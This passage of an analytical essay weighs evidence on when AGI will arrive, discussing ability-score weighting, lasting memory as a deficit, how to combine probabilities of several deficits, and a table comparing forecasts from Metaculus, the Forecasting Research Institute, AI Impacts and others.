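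Fourati prefers to average over the whole range from harmonic to arithmetic, which gives GPT-4 a score of 7 and GPT-5 a score of 24. Fourati notes that 24 is much closer than GPT-5's arithmetic average of 58 to its results on ARC-AGI-2, where two versions scored about 18% and 10%. The match was probably a coincidence, because by July 2026 Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, while a model with no lasting memory could not score above about 40 on Fourati's measure, even with full marks for everything else.

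Equal weights are also open to question. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) argues that a slow system can still learn and reason, while one that stores nothing cannot build on its experience. This suggests that memory storage should count for more than the 10% it gets under equal weights. But Reynolds's illustrative weights, based largely on how closely each ability correlates with general intelligence in people, give it only 7%. These weights reduce the effect of GPT-5's worst weakness and raise its total from 57 to about 64.

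Nearly everyone who takes an intelligence test can form new memories, so the results show how much it matters to have a somewhat better memory than other people, but not what happens to a mind that forms none. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights would be reasonable and that the total score can mislead. They write that a system with 90% overall and zero for storing memories would have "a form of 'amnesia'", and they recommend publishing all ten scores.

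### Whether workarounds count

Even the zero depends on what is tested. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for a system's use of one strength to cover for a weakness. Their main example is a huge context window that stands in for lasting memory. Another is a search tool that makes up for unreliable recall. They say these workarounds can make a system look more general than it is, and that long contexts are too costly and unwieldy for work that builds up over weeks.

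*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) instead recommends testing how well a system keeps track of information over time, while staying neutral about how its memory works. The sales assistant would pass if it put February in the right quarter on Tuesday, even if it relied on a note its harness loaded.

For forecasts about work, the neutral approach seems better. As long as the report is right, an employer has no reason to care whether the correction is stored in a file or in the model's weights. If workarounds do fail over weeks, a test that lasts for weeks will show it, so testers don't need to ban them in advance. Similarly, Reynolds asks for tests to be repeated after a delay, because a single session can't show whether a model keeps an ability.

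Scores for newer models would help, but in August 2026 the project's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd guessed that GPT-5.4 in a good harness would do better than GPT-5, especially on memory, but would not reach 100% on every ability. He also doubted that 100% would be enough for AGI, because some missing abilities are hard to test. Patel similarly expects another gap to become visible once models can learn on the job.

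An ability can also be necessary for AGI but not for the changes that people want to forecast. Hendrycks and colleagues name two other kinds of AI that could come before or after AGI. "Recursive AI" could do all of AI research by itself, and "replacement AI" could do almost every job better and more cheaply than people. If AI research needs little lasting memory, the sales assistant's weakness might delay AGI as they define it but barely delay recursive AI.

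### Why "no model does this yet" is weak evidence

*On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* predicts that AGI will not even be close by that date. Its first reason is that leading models did badly on ARC-AGI and ARC-AGI-2, which people find easy. The prediction may still come true, but ARC-AGI-2 no longer supports it after Claude Opus 5's result. Scores on ARC-AGI-3, the successor to ARC-AGI-2, also rose sharply within six months of its release.

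Models score low on new benchmarks partly because designers look for tasks that current models fail. Lists of deficits have the same bias. Until AGI arrives, such a list will always have something on it, so its existence is compatible with AGI being one year away or thirty. Todd's 2026 list included simple web navigation, which he said models still often failed at. By November, Anthropic was reporting a high score for Fable 5.2 on a test of computer use.

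A gap is stronger evidence when people have tried hard to close it and failed. Suppose an ability is either easy, with a 50% chance that researchers will achieve it in any year of serious work, or hard, with a 10% chance. Five years of serious work would fail about 3% of the time if the ability were easy and 59% of the time if it were hard. After five such years, someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should be about 95% sure that the ability is hard. If nobody had worked on it during those years, the remaining gap would not change the original odds.

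Lasting memory falls somewhere in between. Researchers have known about catastrophic forgetting for more than 35 years, but for most of that time had no LLMs to work with. Greenblatt thought in 2025 that the companies still had cheaper ways to improve their models, so they may not have tried very hard to solve the problem. The small experiments of 2025 and 2026 did reduce forgetting.

Knowing why a model fails is also better evidence for a forecast than knowing only that it fails. The sales assistant forgets because its weights are fixed, so we can predict that it will keep forgetting, however good it becomes at spreadsheets, until somebody changes its weights or gives it notes. But engineers can also use a known cause to decide what to fix. For ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, researchers wrote a winning strategy for each public game and had coding agents compare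 it with the models' recorded reasoning to find where the models went wrong. OpenAI similarly found that the harness was discarding its model's reasoning, and fixed the problem.

A known cause is therefore a good reason to expect a deficit to last only if the remedy is difficult or unwelcome. Changing a model's weights during use may be difficult, because new training can erase earlier learning, and unwelcome, because customers want a predictable product. So the second premise is stronger for learning in the weights than it was for unfamiliar puzzles. It is weaker for memory in the broad sense, because models already use notes.

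### Six problems or one

A deficit delays AGI only if AGI needs the missing ability and models continue to lack it. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that AGI needs lasting memory and, if it does, a 60% chance that models will still lack it in five years. She should then give a 42% chance that a lack of lasting memory will delay AGI for five years, even though she thinks each premise is more likely than not.

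A longer list of deficits raises the odds that at least one of them will delay AGI. If six deficits each have a 42% chance of delaying it, and those chances are independent, there is a 96% chance that at least one will. But if all six have the same underlying cause, the chance is still only 42%. Sutskever's view that models generalise badly would make several of the familiar deficits a single problem, whereas Hassabis lists his separately. The number of deficits on a list doesn't show which of them is right.

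A single name can also mislead by covering several different problems. *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5* describes sample efficiency as probably "a crude label for a complex tangle of capabilities". It asks whether people use the same skill to learn to drive in a few dozen hours, to work out the rule of an ARC puzzle from a couple of examples, and to learn a new job. For AI, these are at least partly separate problems, since models now solve most of the puzzles but still don't learn a job as a new employee does. Progress on one part of a deficit may therefore reveal little about the rest.

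### Does a fix take ten years?

Karpathy based his ten-year forecast partly on intuition. He told Patel that the field had gone through two or three "seismic shifts" in his 15 years or so, such as the turn to neural networks after 2012, and that he expected more. At that rate of about one every five to seven years, the next decade might bring one or two. Ten years is a reasonable guess if the missing abilities depend on one such shift, too long if they need none, and probably too short if each needs its own.

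When he spoke of averaging things out to a decade, he may only have meant that his hopeful and gloomy impressions balanced. But averaging doesn't work as a way to combine time estimates for separate problems. If computer use takes four years, memory six and reliability fourteen, the average is eight. Yet if AGI needs all three, it will take fourteen years if researchers work on them at the same time, and twenty-four if they can only work on one after another. If AGI can do without the last one or two nines of reliability, it might take six.

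Self-driving cars give Karpathy's estimate some support from outside LLMs, though how much depends on where we start counting. He still did not consider self-driving finished at the time of the interview, 39 years after the self-driving truck of 1986 and about 11 years after his perfect Waymo ride. The Waymo ride seems the better starting point, because the coding agents of 2025 were also good enough to impress an expert. Adding 11 years to 2025 gives 2036 at the earliest.

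However, the wait should be shorter for software than for self-driving cars. A car that drives correctly 95% of the time is too dangerous to sell, but a coding agent that succeeds 80% of the time is already useful because a programmer can throw away the bad attempts. Sales of the agent then pay for further work. An agent can also run tests and retry a task several times, while a car has one chance to avoid a cyclist.

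Those advantages shrink when nobody checks the work. If an agent sends payments or advises patients on its own, a rare mistake can do as much harm as a driving error, and the last nines of reliability become essential. Karpathy's standard for self-driving was also high, since he wanted cars that were economical and needed no remote helpers. The comparison is therefore more useful for predicting when AI will work unsupervised than when it will become useful under supervision. It suits Karpathy's question about agents, because his test is whether an employer would hire one in place of a person, but it doesn't suit forecasts of how soon agents will change programming.

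It is also only one case, and people remember it because it took so long. AI achieved gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad much sooner than most forecasters expected, which would suggest the opposite lesson. A fairer estimate would start from a list of AI problems drawn up before anyone knew how long each would take.

### Comparing the forecasts

Other forecasters don't start from a list of deficits, but their dates are easy to misread because they are predicting different events.

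*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a spring 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, whose panel includes AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, whom it calls superforecasters. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Because the 2050 date assumes that the panel will agree before 2100, the experts' answers imply only about a 40% chance (half of 80%) of AGI by 2050. The institute's standard for AGI is so high that no single person meets it.

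AI Impacts, a research group, asks AI researchers when unaided machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming that science continues without major disruption. Aguilera Briones cites an earlier median of 2047, with a 10% chance by 2027, while the newer figure is 2042. In the earlier results, researchers gave the full automation of labour a 50% chance by 2116. Some delay between the two makes sense, because firms may be slow to adopt machines or customers may prefer people, but 69 years is very long when machines are already better and cheaper at everything. The wording of the question probably explains much of the gap, so neither date should be taken too literally.

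In July 2026, the typical forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site open to anyone, was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system. The first requires a single system to pass several tests, including a type of Turing test and an old Atari game. The second adds harder tests and some skill with robots, which most definitions of AGI now leave out.

AI Futures, the group behind *AI 2027*, avoids the word AGI. Todd says its milestones include an "automated coder" that could replace a company's whole software engineering staff, a "superhuman AI researcher" that could automate all AI research, and an AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Kokotajlo's 2025 forecast of early 2028 was for coding. OpenAI's date of March 2028 is a target for an automated AI researcher, and a company can set a target it expects to miss.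 Todd puts the chance that AI can automate AI research before 2029 at about 25%.

| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo (AI Futures) | AI codes better than the best programmers | Early 2028 |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher (a target) | March 2028 |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Khoja | At least 95% on the ten-ability test | End of 2028 |
| Metaculus | First general AI system, with some robotics | October 2032 |
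| AI Impacts survey | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters | AI beats top professionals at all mainly non-physical work, if the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | The same | 2050 |

Much of the apparent disagreement arises because the forecasts are about different events. Most of the dates around 2028 are for coding, research or a set of tests, while those in the 2040s are for being better than people at nearly everything. Some disagreement remains about how soon AGI would follow automated research. If an automated researcher arrived in 2028 and AGI only in 2050, automated researchers would have worked continuously for 22 years without removing the remaining deficits. Kokotajlo would find that very hard to believe. Someone who thinks limited chips, slow experiments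 and the need for real-world practice would hold the automated researchers back could accept both dates.

The experts also disagree widely. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the panel's forecasts on many questions about AI and found that about half of the variation came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. A single median doesn't show either. Even so, the vast majority of the forecasts fell far short of what AI company leaders were warning about.

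### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters have often underestimated progress on particular tests. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems did it in July 2025 (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). The institute's newer panel seems to have the same tendency. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

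Some predictions have instead been too optimistic. When researchers released Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of academic questions, the best model scored 8.3%. The researchers thought models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025, but the highest score on 12 February 2026 was 48.4%, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*. That is slightly below the forecast but almost six times the original score, so it is hardly evidence of slow progress.

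Progress has also been slower than in the *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025. How much this matters depends on the size of the lag. If AI were advancing at two thirds of the scenario's speed, an event that the scenario placed in April 2027 would happen in April 2028. The scenario would be wrong by a year, but still much closer than a forecast of 2050.

Metaculus's forecast date for weakly general AI has also moved later, even though models have improved a great deal. Forecasters may have been too optimistic before. But the question requires one system to pass every test in a rather odd set, which includes playing an old Atari game, and companies have little financial reason to train their flagship models to do that. The date could therefore move later because companies aren't interested in the tests, even if none of the required abilities is hard to build.

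These cases suggest that people underestimate how quickly AI will pass a given test and overestimate how quickly such successes will add up to broad ability. Companies can train for a test once it exists, but they reach a broad milestone only when the slowest of the many abilities it requires has developed. If this pattern holds, deficits that somebody can turn into a benchmark should disappear sooner than experts expect, and those that show up only over months of office work should last longer. But the evidence is only a handful of forecasts, and people tend to remember the ones that went badly wrong.

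The Forecasting Research Institute could get better evidence by asking its expert panel about each premise separately: whether AGI requires lasting memory, when models will have it, and how long AGI would take after that. If the forecasts turned out to be wrong, researchers could then tell whether the experts had misjudged the need for memory, the speed of research, or the number of other problems left to solve.
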